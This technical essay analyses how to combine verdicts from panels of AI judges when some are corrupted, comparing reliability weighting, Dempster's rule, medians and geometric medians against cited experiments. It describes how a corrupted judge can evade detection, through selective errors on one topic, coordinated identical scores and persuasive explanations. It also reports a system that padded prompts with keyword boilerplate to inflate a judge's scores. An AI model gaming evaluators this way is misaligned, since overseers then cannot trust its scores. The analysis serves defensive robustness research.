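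Traganitis and Giannakis studied adversaries who work together. In one simulation, 60 annotators sorted 5,000 items into three classes, and each annotator labelled about a fifth of the items. The adversaries all gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the rest. As the number of adversaries increased, Dawid–Skene's accuracy quickly fell to about 50%, which is what it would have achieved by copying the adversaries on every item. Majority voting did better until half of the annotators were adversaries.

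Dawid–Skene fails here because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If judges B and C always vote the same way, c_BC is 1 and c_AB equals c_AC. The three-judge formula then gives B and C an accuracy of 100%, whatever their true accuracy.

The researchers' own method tests for this kind of coordination. When annotators err independently, a few numbers per annotator determine how often any two agree, as with c_jk = a_j a_k in the two-verdict case. A table of agreement rates therefore has a simple structure, which annotators disturb if they coordinate their errors. The method splits the annotators into two groups by how well they fit this structure. Identifying the honest group requires outside information, either that most annotators are honest or that one particular annotator is. With one trusted annotator, the method outperformed the others for most proportions of adversaries, including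 some above one half.

The method needs more honest annotators than most panels of judges have. With K possible verdicts, it needs more than K² of them, so at least five for a choice between two answers and at least 26 for a five-point scale. The adversaries must also corrupt enough items for the method to detect them. When they behaved like ordinary annotators on most items and coordinated on only a few, the method put everyone in the same group and detected no adversaries.

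## How a corrupted judge differs from a noisy sensor

Reliability weighting suits sensors whose readings are sometimes noisy. The argument for using it on AI judges as well rests on four premises:

- A source's measured reliability falls when it makes errors.
- A source that was reliable in the past will be reliable on the item at hand.
- Sources fail separately, so most are right when one is wrong.
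- Errors are not aimed at the outcome, so they do no more damage than chance would produce.

A corrupted judge can violate all four premises, though they are plausible for a camera in fog. Blurred images make the classifier less confident, and the camera's record in earlier fog is a fair guide to how it will perform in later fog. The fog doesn't affect the microphone, and it doesn't arrive specifically when a wrong picture would do the most harm.

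### Wrong and confident

Suppose an honest source has evidence (8, 0) and a false source has evidence (0, 38). The false source's uncertainty is 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the honest one. Dempster's rule combines the two into a belief of 0.79 in the wrong class and 0.17 in the right one. The combined uncertainty is 0.04, lower than that of either source. In the earlier example, where the second source had evidence (0, 1), the belief in the wrong class was 0.09.

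In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate attacks by slightly changing one randomly chosen view of each test item to make it as misleading as possible. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original and attacked items, including results for their own method, RDML.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | ECML | RDML |
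|---|---|---|---|
| PIE (faces) | 91.9 → 17.8 | 93.7 → 41.6 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| Scene (places) | 67.7 → 18.2 | 73.2 → 6.7 | 74.4 → 48.7 |
| Leaves | 86.8 → 21.0 | 94.6 → 54.4 | 97.9 → 87.3 |
| NUS-WIDE (web images) | 35.7 → 15.4 | 41.2 → 16.8 | 46.7 → 29.8 |
| MSRC (objects) | 92.4 → 72.4 | 92.4 → 80.0 | 99.5 → 89.1 |
| Fashion (clothing) | 95.4 → 31.3 | 95.2 → 18.3 | 99.0 → 91.2 |

In the earlier tests with random noise and mismatched views, ECML lost only about 11 points on PIE and 19 on places. Under attack, it lost 52 and 67. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests altered only some of the items and the attacked results varied a lot between runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a method's performance on noisy views is a poor predictor of its performance on attacked ones.

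The attack also lowered ECML's estimated uncertainty on PIE, which should have risen. A developer who sent uncertain items to a person would therefore have sent fewer items even though more verdicts were wrong.

RDML does better because it learns from attacked examples. It first trains a network on a mix of clean and attacked examples to estimate evidence. It then uses that network to identify the sound features of a view, repairs some of the others and reduces the influence of the rest before applying Dempster's rule. Without the step that separates sound features from altered ones, accuracy under attack dropped to 5.4% on PIE and 11.3% on leaves, but on places it fell only from 48.7% to 46.1%.

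RDML's training also includes a consistency objective, which pushes the views to agree. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 to 2.5 points on the three datasets tested, less than the typical variation between runs, so the objective contributed little to RDML's resistance.

These experiments altered the data that a sound network received, whereas a corrupted judge receives sound data and returns altered scores. A rule that uses only the resulting evidence can't distinguish the two cases. However, RDML's repairs require each view's features, which a developer wouldn't have if a judge returned only a score. RDML was also trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, so its results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

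### One bad source out of three

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that two good sources often fail to outweigh one bad one. They trained networks to recognise actions in kitchen videos, detect objects on the road, and tell whether film reviewers' opinions were positive or negative. Each network had three sources of data, and they altered one at a time to cause the largest possible error.

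The researchers compared four approaches. Standard fusion feeds the features from all three sources into a final network. The learned-weights method adjusts each source's influence for each item and was trained on both clean and attacked examples. The researchers developed the odd-one-out method themselves. The last approach leaves out the altered source, which requires knowing which one it is. Scores are the percentage of correct answers for actions and opinions, and average precision for cars.

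| Task | Altered source | Standard fusion | Learned weights | Odd one out | Altered source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Images | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Actions | Motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Actions | Sound | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars | Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars | Laser depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
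| Opinions | Sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Opinions | Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Opinions | Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

On unaltered data, standard fusion scored 30.2 on actions, 93.5 on cars and 79.8 on opinions. Altering just one source reduced action recognition to zero. Altering the text made the verdicts on opinions less accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, the closest equivalent to averaging judges' scores, did no better, scoring zero on actions and between 3 and 13 on cars.

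The odd-one-out method adds a small network that compares the features from all three sources. This network estimates four probabilities, one for each source being the altered one and one for no source being altered. Four separate combiners then process the features. Three of them each leave out one source, and the fourth uses all three. The final result is

z = o_1 e_1 + o_2 e_2 + o_3 e_3 + o_4 e_4

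where e_1 is the output of the combiner that ignores source 1, o_1 is the probability that source 1 is the altered one, and so on. If the network is 90% sure that the camera is at fault, the combiner that ignores the camera supplies 90% of the result.

This is still reliability weighting, but a source's weight now depends on whether it fits with the others rather than on its confidence. The method beat learned weights by 8 to 15 points on actions, 28 to 48 on cars and 4 to 7 on opinions. On unaltered data, it did about as well as standard fusion, scoring slightly higher on actions and opinions and three points lower on cars.

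The network identifies an altered source more reliably when the sources have more in common. It did so 94–98% of the time for road scenes, where the camera and both depth maps show the same objects, and 73–89% of the time for kitchen videos, where a sound and an image may have little in common. It also wrongly suspected a source in a third of unaltered kitchen videos. A panel of judges should be closer to the road scenes, since all the judges read the same answer.

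But usually only a panel's final scores are available to compare, and Yang and colleagues found final outputs less useful than features. When the network compared the three sources' separate predictions about a kitchen video, it identified the altered source only 41–55% of the time. When three judges choose between two answers, leaving out the one who disagrees is the same as taking a majority vote.

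### A good record with a few exceptions

When a judge is corrupted only on some cases, its past accuracy is a poor guide to its next verdict. Tahmasebian et al., in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, describe the same pattern among online workers, where adversaries answer some tasks reliably but give wrong answers on the ones they target.

Suppose judge C is wrong on every item about one topic, which makes up 2% of all items, and right on the rest. Judges A and B are honest, make independent errors and are right 85% of the time on every topic. C's log-odds weight is 3.89, more than A and B's combined 3.47, so the panel always adopts C's verdict, even on the topic where C is always wrong.

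| Rule | Right on all items | Right on C's chosen topic |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 98.0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 97.2% | 72.3% |

A developer who compared these rules on a random sample of items would probably choose the weighted vote, because it is right slightly more often. The estimate of C's overall accuracy is correct, but it doesn't apply to the topic the attacker chose. Majority voting becomes the better choice if a mistake on that topic does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere. An attacker would presumably choose a topic where mistakes are harmful.

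A larger labelled sample doesn't solve the problem by itself. A random sample of 100 items has an 87% chance of including at least one on the affected topic, but C would still typically get 98 right and look like the best judge. Ten labelled items from the topic would reveal the problem, since C would get all ten wrong. With Li's adjustment for small samples, C's weight on that topic would be −2.40, so its votes would count in reverse. But a developer sampling at random would need about 500 labels to get ten on this topic, and would also have to think of grouping the items by topic.

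A judge's record can mislead even without an attacker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched human labels only 51.9% of the time. A reliability weight based on the 80% figure would have been far too high.

### Do the other judges fail separately?

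Yang and colleagues note that several sensors rarely fail at once, particularly when they are physically separate. AI judges, however, learn from overlapping data, and Acharya and colleagues report that correlations between judges are typically 0.3 to 0.7.

When judges share errors, the honest judge can become the outlier. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) describes a case where several related views contain evidence that a situation is safe, while another view correctly indicates a risk. A rule that treats the related views as independent counts the same evidence repeatedly and can outweigh the correct view. Suppose judges A and B make the same mistake and each has evidence of 8 for the bad answer, while judge C has evidence of 20 for the good one. If the shared evidence were counted once, the good answer would win by 20 to 8. Dempster's rule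 combines the evidence from A and B into 48, so the bad answer wins.

Shared errors among honest judges don't always help a corrupted one, though. In the previous example, majority voting is right on C's chosen topic only when A and B are both right. That happens 72% of the time if their errors are independent, but 79% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. On the other topics, the correlation makes majority voting less accurate, because A and B are both wrong 8.6% of the time instead of 2.3%. Overall, the majority's accuracy drops from 97.2% to 91.1%.

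### Errors aimed at the outcome

According to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), most methods that weight workers by reliability assume workers mean well and that their errors come from unavoidable randomness. Random errors often do no harm because the other sources outvote them. In a majority vote among judges A, B and C, C's verdict matters only when A and B disagree, which happens on 25.5% of items if each is right 85% of the time.

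If C is wrong on a random 2% of items, its errors change about 0.5% of the panel's verdicts. If all of C's errors fall on items where A and B disagree, they change 2% of the verdicts. That is four times as many, although C's accuracy is the same. C's errors can concentrate on these items to some extent without an attacker, because all the judges are more likely to make mistakes on difficult items.

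Another experiment by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how much an alteration's effect depends on which system it is designed to mislead. For the results above, they chose each alteration with full knowledge of the fusion system and the other two sources. They repeated the action-recognition test with alterations designed to mislead a network that used only the altered source. The table gives the range of scores across the three sources.

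| Method | Aimed at one source's network | Aimed at the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fusion | 0.1–0.4 | 0.0 |
| Learned weights | 22.7–26.3 | 6.2–14.3 |
| Odd one out | 24.5–27.1 | 16.8–22.1 |

Learned weights worked almost as well as the odd-one-out method when the alterations did not take the fusion system into account, but they did much worse when the alterations did. Reliability weighting can therefore cope with a badly wrong source, provided the weights have been trained on such failures and nobody has designed the errors to get past them. Standard fusion failed in both cases, so an attacker could defeat it without knowing anything about the rest of the system.

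### Attacks on sensors

One could object that people attack sensors too, so sensor fusion should already have an answer to corruption. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) reviews and extends research on such attacks. One application is radio networks in which many devices report whether a frequency is in use and a central computer combines their reports. Someone who controls a few devices can send false reports to keep the frequency for themselves or to cause interference.

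The usual defence is a reputation scheme. The central computer takes several votes and counts how often each device's report matched the result. It then discards the devices whose reports differed too often and repeats the vote with the rest. In one scheme that Kallas reviews, the chance of catching a compromised device could exceed 95% when fewer than 40% of devices were compromised, and the scheme almost never removed an uncompromised one.

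Kallas also simulated a harder case with 100 devices, 46 of which always reversed their reports. Each device's observation was right 80% of the time, and the computer calculated reputations over four occasions. With no devices removed, the network was wrong 27.5% of the time. Removing devices by counting disagreements cut this to 19.8%. A more refined score, based on how clearly all the reports together indicated what a device had really observed, cut it to 13.8%, but it requires knowing what fraction of the devices is compromised.

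These schemes generally need an honest majority. Suppose a fraction α of devices always reverse their observations, and every device's observation is wrong with probability ε. The probability that a randomly chosen report is wrong is then

α(1 − ε) + (1 − α)ε

When α is one half, this is also one half for any ε. The reports then contain no information unless the computer can tell the devices apart. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a related result that the error rate can keep falling exponentially only if fewer than half of the sensors are compromised.

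The exception is when the computer has the expected distribution of honest reports, because it can then pick out devices that deviate from it, even when most devices are compromised. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) adds that this works well only after a very long period of observation. Kallas points out that it fails when honest and false reports have the same distribution. That could easily happen with judges. If the better answer comes first in half of all pairs, an honest judge and one that reverses every verdict will both choose the first answer half the time.

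A panel of three judges with one corrupted has an honest majority, but that majority helps much less than it would in a large network. Suppose each source's observation is independently right 85% of the time, but a third of the sources always report the opposite of what they observe. A majority vote of 99 such sources would be right more than 99.9% of the time, while a vote of three would be right only 76% of the time.

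Simply counting disagreements also fails to detect selective corruption. In the example where C is wrong on only one topic, C disagrees with the majority on 3.7% of items, while A and B each disagree on 12.8%, so a reputation scheme based on this count would remove the honest judges first.

Kallas describes a scheme for excluding sensors that switch to honest reports whenever they are close to being caught. It gives a sensor a point each time its behaviour becomes too suspicious, and ignores it permanently once it has enough points. This worked well in simulations with up to three such sensors, but it could also permanently exclude an honest sensor with a temporary fault. It also relies on false reports making a sensor look suspicious, and C's false reports never make C look suspicious.

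Compromised sensors can do more harm by falsifying half their reports than by falsifying all of them. Kallas simulated a network of 20 devices, each of which made observations that were wrong 10% of the time. The central computer was given the number of compromised devices and used the best possible rule for combining four rounds of reports. With six compromised devices, the computer could often identify them. If they falsified every report, it could reverse those reports, and its error rate was below 0.001%. If they falsified reports half the time, the reports were useless and the error rate was 0.04%. With nine compromised devices, identifying them was harder, and falsifying every report did the most harm, with an error rate of 5.5%.

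Sensor research offers useful defences against corruption, but its strongest results require many sensors, an honest majority, and false reports common enough to leave a pattern. A small panel with a selectively corrupted judge has an honest majority, but too few judges and too few false verdicts to meet the other two conditions.

### Problems specific to AI judges

AI judges have some problems with no close equivalent in sensor networks. Apart from having shared training, they read text that can persuade them. An AI judge often reads an answer together with an argument for why it is right, whereas a depth sensor measures the distance to a wall.

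Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how much such arguments matter. They asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. Each judge saw each image, question and answer both with and without an explanation. The explanations included plain justifications, step-by-step reasoning, and arguments using 41 persuasion techniques.

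| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The gains on right answers largely offset the losses on wrong ones, so average accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Weights based on overall accuracy would hardly have changed, even though the judges had become much worse at catching errors. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification, so this can happen even when an answer isn't written to deceive.

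Plausible explanations also swayed judges on answers they had confidently rejected. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" before seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% for an empty explanation that gave no specific support for the answer.

Twelve of the 14 judges became more willing to accept answers. A persuasive answer can therefore mislead several honest judges at once, making it harder for them to outvote a corrupted one. When given explanations, open-source judges rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more.

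AI judges may also have to assess answers from a model that is learning to get high scores from them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automated system that revised a prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system changed the prompt so that every explanation was surrounded by boilerplate full of those words. This raised the scores without adding anything of substance to the explanations.

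Training a model to raise the panel's combined score can make an accidental flaw in one judge act like a deliberate attack. If the judge overrates a rare kind of bad answer, the flaw has little effect on a random sample of answers. But the model may learn to produce that kind of answer more often, so the judge's errors become more common and its past accuracy is no longer a good guide to its reliability.

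## Medians and other rules that cap one judge's influence

Reliability weights can fail when a judge's record or confidence poorly predicts its next score. A rule such as the median limits how far any one judge can move the result, without requiring an estimate of each judge's reliability. But it also limits a judge that is right when the others are wrong, and it works only while most of the judges are sound.

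### Breakdown points

Besides the median, a developer can use the trimmed mean, which drops the m highest and m lowest scores and averages the rest. If five judges give 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 5.8, the trimmed mean with m = 1 is 6.7 and the median is 7. With three judges and m = 1, the trimmed mean is the median. The developer has to choose m without knowing how many judges are corrupted. If m is too small, corrupted scores can remain in the average, and if m is too large, the rule discards sound ones.

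A rule's breakdown point is the largest fraction of scores an attacker can replace without being able to move the result arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is zero because changing one of N scores by T changes the mean by T/N, so an attacker facing a larger panel only needs a larger T.

The median stays between the lowest and highest sound scores as long as more than half of the judges are sound. Suppose two of five judges are corrupted. The median is the third-lowest score, so only two scores can be below it, and it can't be higher than all three sound scores. For the same reason, it can't be lower than all three. A panel of three can tolerate one corrupted judge and a panel of five can tolerate two, but a panel of four can tolerate only one. Once half of the judges are corrupted, there is no way to tell from the scores alone which half to believe.

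*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses the median of five judges to rate the harmfulness of medical answers, overstates this protection. It claims that if two judges are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. But if the three sound judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the other two give 1, the panel's median is 0.6, while the sound judges' median is 0.2. The corrupted judges can move the result as far as the sound judges' highest or lowest score, but no further.

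In a panel of three, C can always make the result equal to the lower of A's and B's scores by giving a zero. If A's and B's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this lowers the score by 0.56σ on average. If C gives the good answer a zero and the bad answer a 10, the comparison shifts by 1.13σ on average. That can change which answer wins when the two are close in quality, but it did not in the earlier example, where A and B both scored the good answer at least 7 and the bad one at most 4.

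### Strict and lenient judges

Taking the median of the scores can also go wrong when sound judges use the scale differently. Suppose A gives the good answer 9 and the bad one 7, B gives them 6 and 4, and C gives them 0 and 10. The good answer's median is 6 and the bad answer's is 7, so the bad answer wins, although A and B both prefer the good one by two points. The solution is to subtract each judge's score for the bad answer from their score for the good one, then take the median of the differences. These are +2, +2 and −10, so the median is +2 and the good answer wins. A majority vote would also pick the good answer.

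Judges often differ in severity. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from 1 to 5, Acharya and colleagues found that three Claude models scored the truthfulness of answers 0.5 to 0.8 points too low on average, while several small open models scored it too high by similar amounts.

The problem disappears when judges only answer yes or no, because the median of three is then a majority vote. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median for this reason. If two judges decide that a model met a requirement and one decides that it did not, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. In the two categories that require the most legal judgment, replacing the median with the mean would change more than half of the panel's scores by over 0.05. The benchmark also excludes any judge from the same company as the model being tested. This avoids one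 bias but can leave a panel of two, whose median is the same as its mean.

### The geometric median

Judges often score several attributes of an answer, such as correctness and clarity. A developer could take the median of each attribute separately. Acharya and colleagues instead recommend the geometric median, in a method they call RoPoLL. If we treat each judge's scores as a point s_k, the geometric median is the point z that minimises the total distance to the judges' points:

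|z − s_1| + |z − s_2| + … + |z − s_N|

With one attribute, this is the ordinary median.

The geometric median is the point z where the pulls from all the judges' points cancel, if each point pulls with the same force regardless of distance. A corrupted minority can't drag z far from the sound judges' points, because from far away those points all lie in nearly the same direction and their combined pull is stronger than the minority's. The breakdown point is therefore again one half.

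Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 on each of two attributes. Judge A gives it (2, 2), judge B gives it (3, 3) and judge C gives it (0, 5).

| Rule | Combined scores | Distance from correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67, 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Median of each attribute | 2.00, 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21, 2.79 | 0.41 |

We calculate the geometric median by starting from the mean, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, taking the weighted average, and repeating until the estimate settles. In the example, A and B each get a final weight of 0.44 and C gets 0.12. The geometric median is therefore a weighted average, but the weights depend only on how well a judge's scores for this answer fit with the others'. If C's errors were twice as large in the same direction, its weight would shrink enough to leave the result unchanged.

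The geometric median also comes with a guarantee about accuracy. If all but a fraction α of the judges are within a distance r of the correct scores, the geometric median is within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of them. This is 1.15r with one corrupted judge out of three, 1.34r with two out of five, and 3.6r with 49 out of 100. The guarantee is only useful if the sound judges are accurate, since r measures their errors.

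Adding more judges does not remove the effect of corruption if the corrupted fraction α stays the same. Acharya and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any rule that uses only the scores has an error at least proportional to σα/(1 − α), where σ measures the sound judges' noise. Noisy judges give overlapping ranges of scores to answers of slightly different quality. Corrupted judges can add scores that make two such answers look identical, and then no rule can distinguish them from the scores alone, however many judges there are.

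### Testing the geometric median on AI judges

Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL with 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The judges scored 1,000 answers from HelpSteer 2, which people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and 1,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated on four attributes. They also scored 100 comparisons from HelpSteer 3, where each judge's assessment was a single number, so the geometric median was the ordinary median.

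The researchers formed four panels of three judges and replaced between 10% and 50% of the individual scores with corrupted ones. They measured each rule's root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Corrupted scores | Error with geometric median and mean |
|---|---|
| All zeros | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Each attribute randomly set to the top or bottom of the scale | 1.18 and about 1.45 |
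| Far outside the scale | 9.2 and 4,951 |

The first two rows cover a panel with 89 billion parameters in total, at all corruption rates. The third covers a 38-billion-parameter panel on HelpSteer 2 with 30% of scores corrupted, and the last covers the 89-billion-parameter panel on HelpSteer 2 with 40% corrupted.

When no judge was corrupted, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. If three judges had independent, normally distributed errors, the ordinary median's error would be 16% higher than the mean's. The actual increase was probably smaller because the judges shared some of their errors, which neither the mean nor the median reduces.

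The researchers also replaced some of the judges' scores with the correct score plus random noise. The mean then did slightly better than the geometric median, as theory predicts for unbiased noise. Both rules improved as more scores were replaced, so the artificial noise evidently did less harm than the judges' own errors. The case for the geometric median therefore depends on how often judges make biased errors.

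### How much of the advantage is real?

In the most dramatic result, the mean's error reached 4,951 on a scale that ends at 4 because some of the injected scores were enormous. A developer could easily reject such scores. If the software discarded or limited scores outside the scale, one judge out of three could move the mean by at most 4/3, or about 1.33 points, on any attribute. The geometric median's error of 9.2 was also more than twice the length of the scale, so neither method's result would have been usable.

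The experiment also corrupted each score independently, so the number of bad scores varied from answer to answer. At a corruption rate of 30%, about 22% of answers had at least two corrupted scores out of three, too many for a median to be reliable.

This may explain why zeros and inverted scores produced so little difference between the rules. Suppose sound judges are always exactly right and corrupted judges all give the same wrong score, D points away. If a fraction r of scores is corrupted, the mean squared errors are

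mean: D² × (r/3 + 2r²/3)

median: D² × (3r² − 2r³)

The median has a lower root mean squared error than the mean only when r is below one sixth. When r is 30%, the error is 0.46D for the median and 0.40D for the mean, although the median is exactly right on 78% of answers and the mean on only 34%. The better rule therefore depends on whether many moderate errors do more harm than fewer, larger ones.

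The geometric median has an advantage when corrupted judges set each attribute randomly to the top or bottom of the scale, because two such judges rarely agree. Suppose an answer deserves a 2 on each of four attributes. The one sound judge gives (2, 2, 2, 2), and the two corrupted judges give (4, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0). For the first attribute, the median is 4, the mean is 3.33 and the geometric median is 2.85, which is the closest to the correct score even though two of the three judges are corrupted. An attacker who controlled both corrupted judges could remove this advantage by having them give identical scores, which would then become the panel's result.

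The experiment was equally likely to replace any judge's score, so a judge's track record couldn't help predict which scores had been replaced. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the geometric median with reliability weights. It also doesn't test a panel in which the same judge is always corrupted, which would be easier for the median because each answer would have at most one corrupted score.

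### Adaptive weights against the median

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares medians with learned weights more directly. It studies networks in which independent operators run language models and are paid partly according to the quality of the output. Five small models score each output from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers used 2,000 outputs from question-answering and summarisation tasks, and took word overlap with the reference as a rough measure of true quality.

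One of the five evaluators was naturally misleading. Its scores correlated with quality at −0.49 overall and −0.64 on questions. The other four had correlations of 0.39, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75. Averaging all five gave a correlation of 0.581, while the trimmed mean gave 0.725 and the median 0.748. The median did about as well as the best single evaluator, and using it didn't require knowing which evaluator was best.

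The researchers did not report this correlation for their adaptive weights. These start out equal and change after each output according to

new weight = old weight × (1 + λ(0.5 − d))

where λ sets the speed of learning and d is the distance between the evaluator's score and the panel's weighted average, divided by 10. Upper and lower limits keep the weights within a fixed range.

An evaluator therefore loses weight only when its score is more than five points from the average. This seldom happens, partly because the evaluator's own score pulls the average toward it. In the three-judge example, C is exactly 5 points from the average on the good answer and 4.33 points from it on the bad one. With equal starting weights, C's weight would stay the same after the good answer and rise after the bad one. In the experiment, even the misleading evaluator was only 2.1 points from the consensus on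 average, and the others were 0.9 to 1.0 points away. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that many weights can rise to the limit, which makes the weighted average nearly the same as the plain one.

The results of their simulated attacks fit this explanation. The table shows how much average payments to the models changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Adaptive weights |
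|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The adaptive weights did almost exactly as well as the mean in every case. As expected, the median did worse than both when the attackers all pushed scores in the same direction, because three evaluators drawn from the five scored each output, and at least two of those three were always malicious.

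The table is weak evidence about accuracy because it measures average payments. Under random noise, overpayments and underpayments largely cancel, so the average can stay almost constant even if the panel often misjudges individual outputs.

The weighting rule in this comparison did no better than the mean, but it was poorly tuned, and better weights might do much more. If the threshold had been 1.5 points instead of 5, the misleading evaluator would have tended to lose weight while the others gained it. The researchers suggest adjusting the updates and adding occasional tasks with a more reliable measure of quality.

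### A panel with a growing number of corrupted judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) tests how many corrupted judges the geometric median can withstand. Ten models answered one multiple-choice question, including a saboteur whose answer contained advertisements and altered numbers. Eight uncorrupted judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. Jo and Park then added corrupted judges, which gave the saboteur's answer full marks and every other answer zero.

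Using the geometric median, the panel chose a correct answer with up to six corrupted judges and the saboteur's answer with seven. The sound judges' scores, each out of 100, add up to 710 for the best answer and 181 for the saboteur's. Each corrupted judge adds 100 to the saboteur's total, so under a plain mean the saboteur's answer would still have lost with five corrupted judges. In this example, the geometric median withstood only one more corrupted judge than the mean would have.

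A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that a corrupted minority can't move the result arbitrarily far. On a limited scale, the minority can still move it far enough to change the winner, as seven corrupted judges out of 15 did here. The corrupted judges gave identical scores, so their pulls added up fully, while some of the sound judges' pull cancelled out because their scores differed.

The ordinary median of the total scores would have done better here. If all seven corrupted judges give an answer zero, its median is the lowest score from a sound judge, and if they all give it full marks, its median is the highest score from a sound judge. The best answer would therefore have received 66 and the saboteur's 39. Every sound judge's score for the best answer was higher than any sound judge's score for the saboteur's, which is enough for the median to rank the two correctly.

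Jo and Park also report that the full system answered 71 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which the models vote on a leader's proposal. Those figures depend on an assumption about which proposal the vote would accept, and they don't compare the geometric median with the mean.

### The theory of adversarial experts

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, asked when trimming is the best possible rule. In their model, n experts vote yes or no, and k of them are adversaries who know the right answer, see the others' votes and can work together. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their errors can be related in any way. A rule turns the votes into an estimated probability that the answer is yes. The best rule has the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with an ideal rule that sees only the honest votes and knows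 how the honest experts' errors are related.

When the loss is the distance between the estimate and the truth, and there are not too many adversaries, the best rule is a trimmed mean. If k of the experts are adversaries, the rule discards k yes votes and k no votes, and the estimate is the share of yes votes among the rest. With ten experts, two of them adversaries, and seven yes votes, the estimate is (7 − 2)/(10 − 4), or 0.83. With three experts, one of them an adversary, the rule is the same as a majority vote.

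How many adversaries are too many depends on the honest experts' accuracy. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right with probability p in either case, Guo and Kong's condition simplifies to

k/n ≤ 1 − 1/(2p)

One adversary out of three is therefore acceptable only if p is at least 0.75. If C always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when A and B are both right. In the worst case, A and B never make mistakes on the same item, so the panel is wrong with probability 2(1 − p). That is 30% for judges that are right 85% of the time and 50% for judges that are right 75% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With less accurate judges, the best rule for the worst case is to ignore the panel, so capping C's influence can't make up for weak judges.

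The developer also has to know or at least estimate k. Guo and Kong find that the rule's worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in that estimate.

They also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each about 85% accurate, that decided whether a picture belonged to a particular class. They added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. Plain averaging worked well with a few adversaries but got much worse as their number grew, while majority voting remained about 96% accurate. When a few adversaries answered at random instead, averaging beat the rule designed for the worst case, because that rule was too cautious.

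### Combining weights and caps

The theory suggests one way to combine a cap with information about reliability. If the loss is the squared distance from the truth, which penalises overconfidence, the best rule uses the honest judges' accuracy to set how confident the panel should be, while the votes still determine which answer it prefers. With three judges, one of them adversarial and the other two 85% accurate, a two-to-one vote for yes should give yes a probability of 0.70 instead of 1. If the accuracy is completely unknown, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the votes.

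A developer who also wants to give better judges more influence can use a weighted median. This method sorts the scores and adds up the judges' weights, starting from the lowest score, until the total passes half of all the weight. The score at that point is the result, and it stays within the range of the sound judges' scores as long as those judges have more than half of the weight.

In the earlier example where C was right on everything except one topic, C had a log-odds weight of 3.89, while A and B had 1.73 each. C therefore has 53% of the weight, and the weighted median is always C's score. Limiting every judge to less than half of the weight would prevent this, but any two judges would then outweigh the third, and the weighted median would be the same as the ordinary median. With three judges, a weighted median can't both protect against any one corrupted judge and let the weights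 influence the result.

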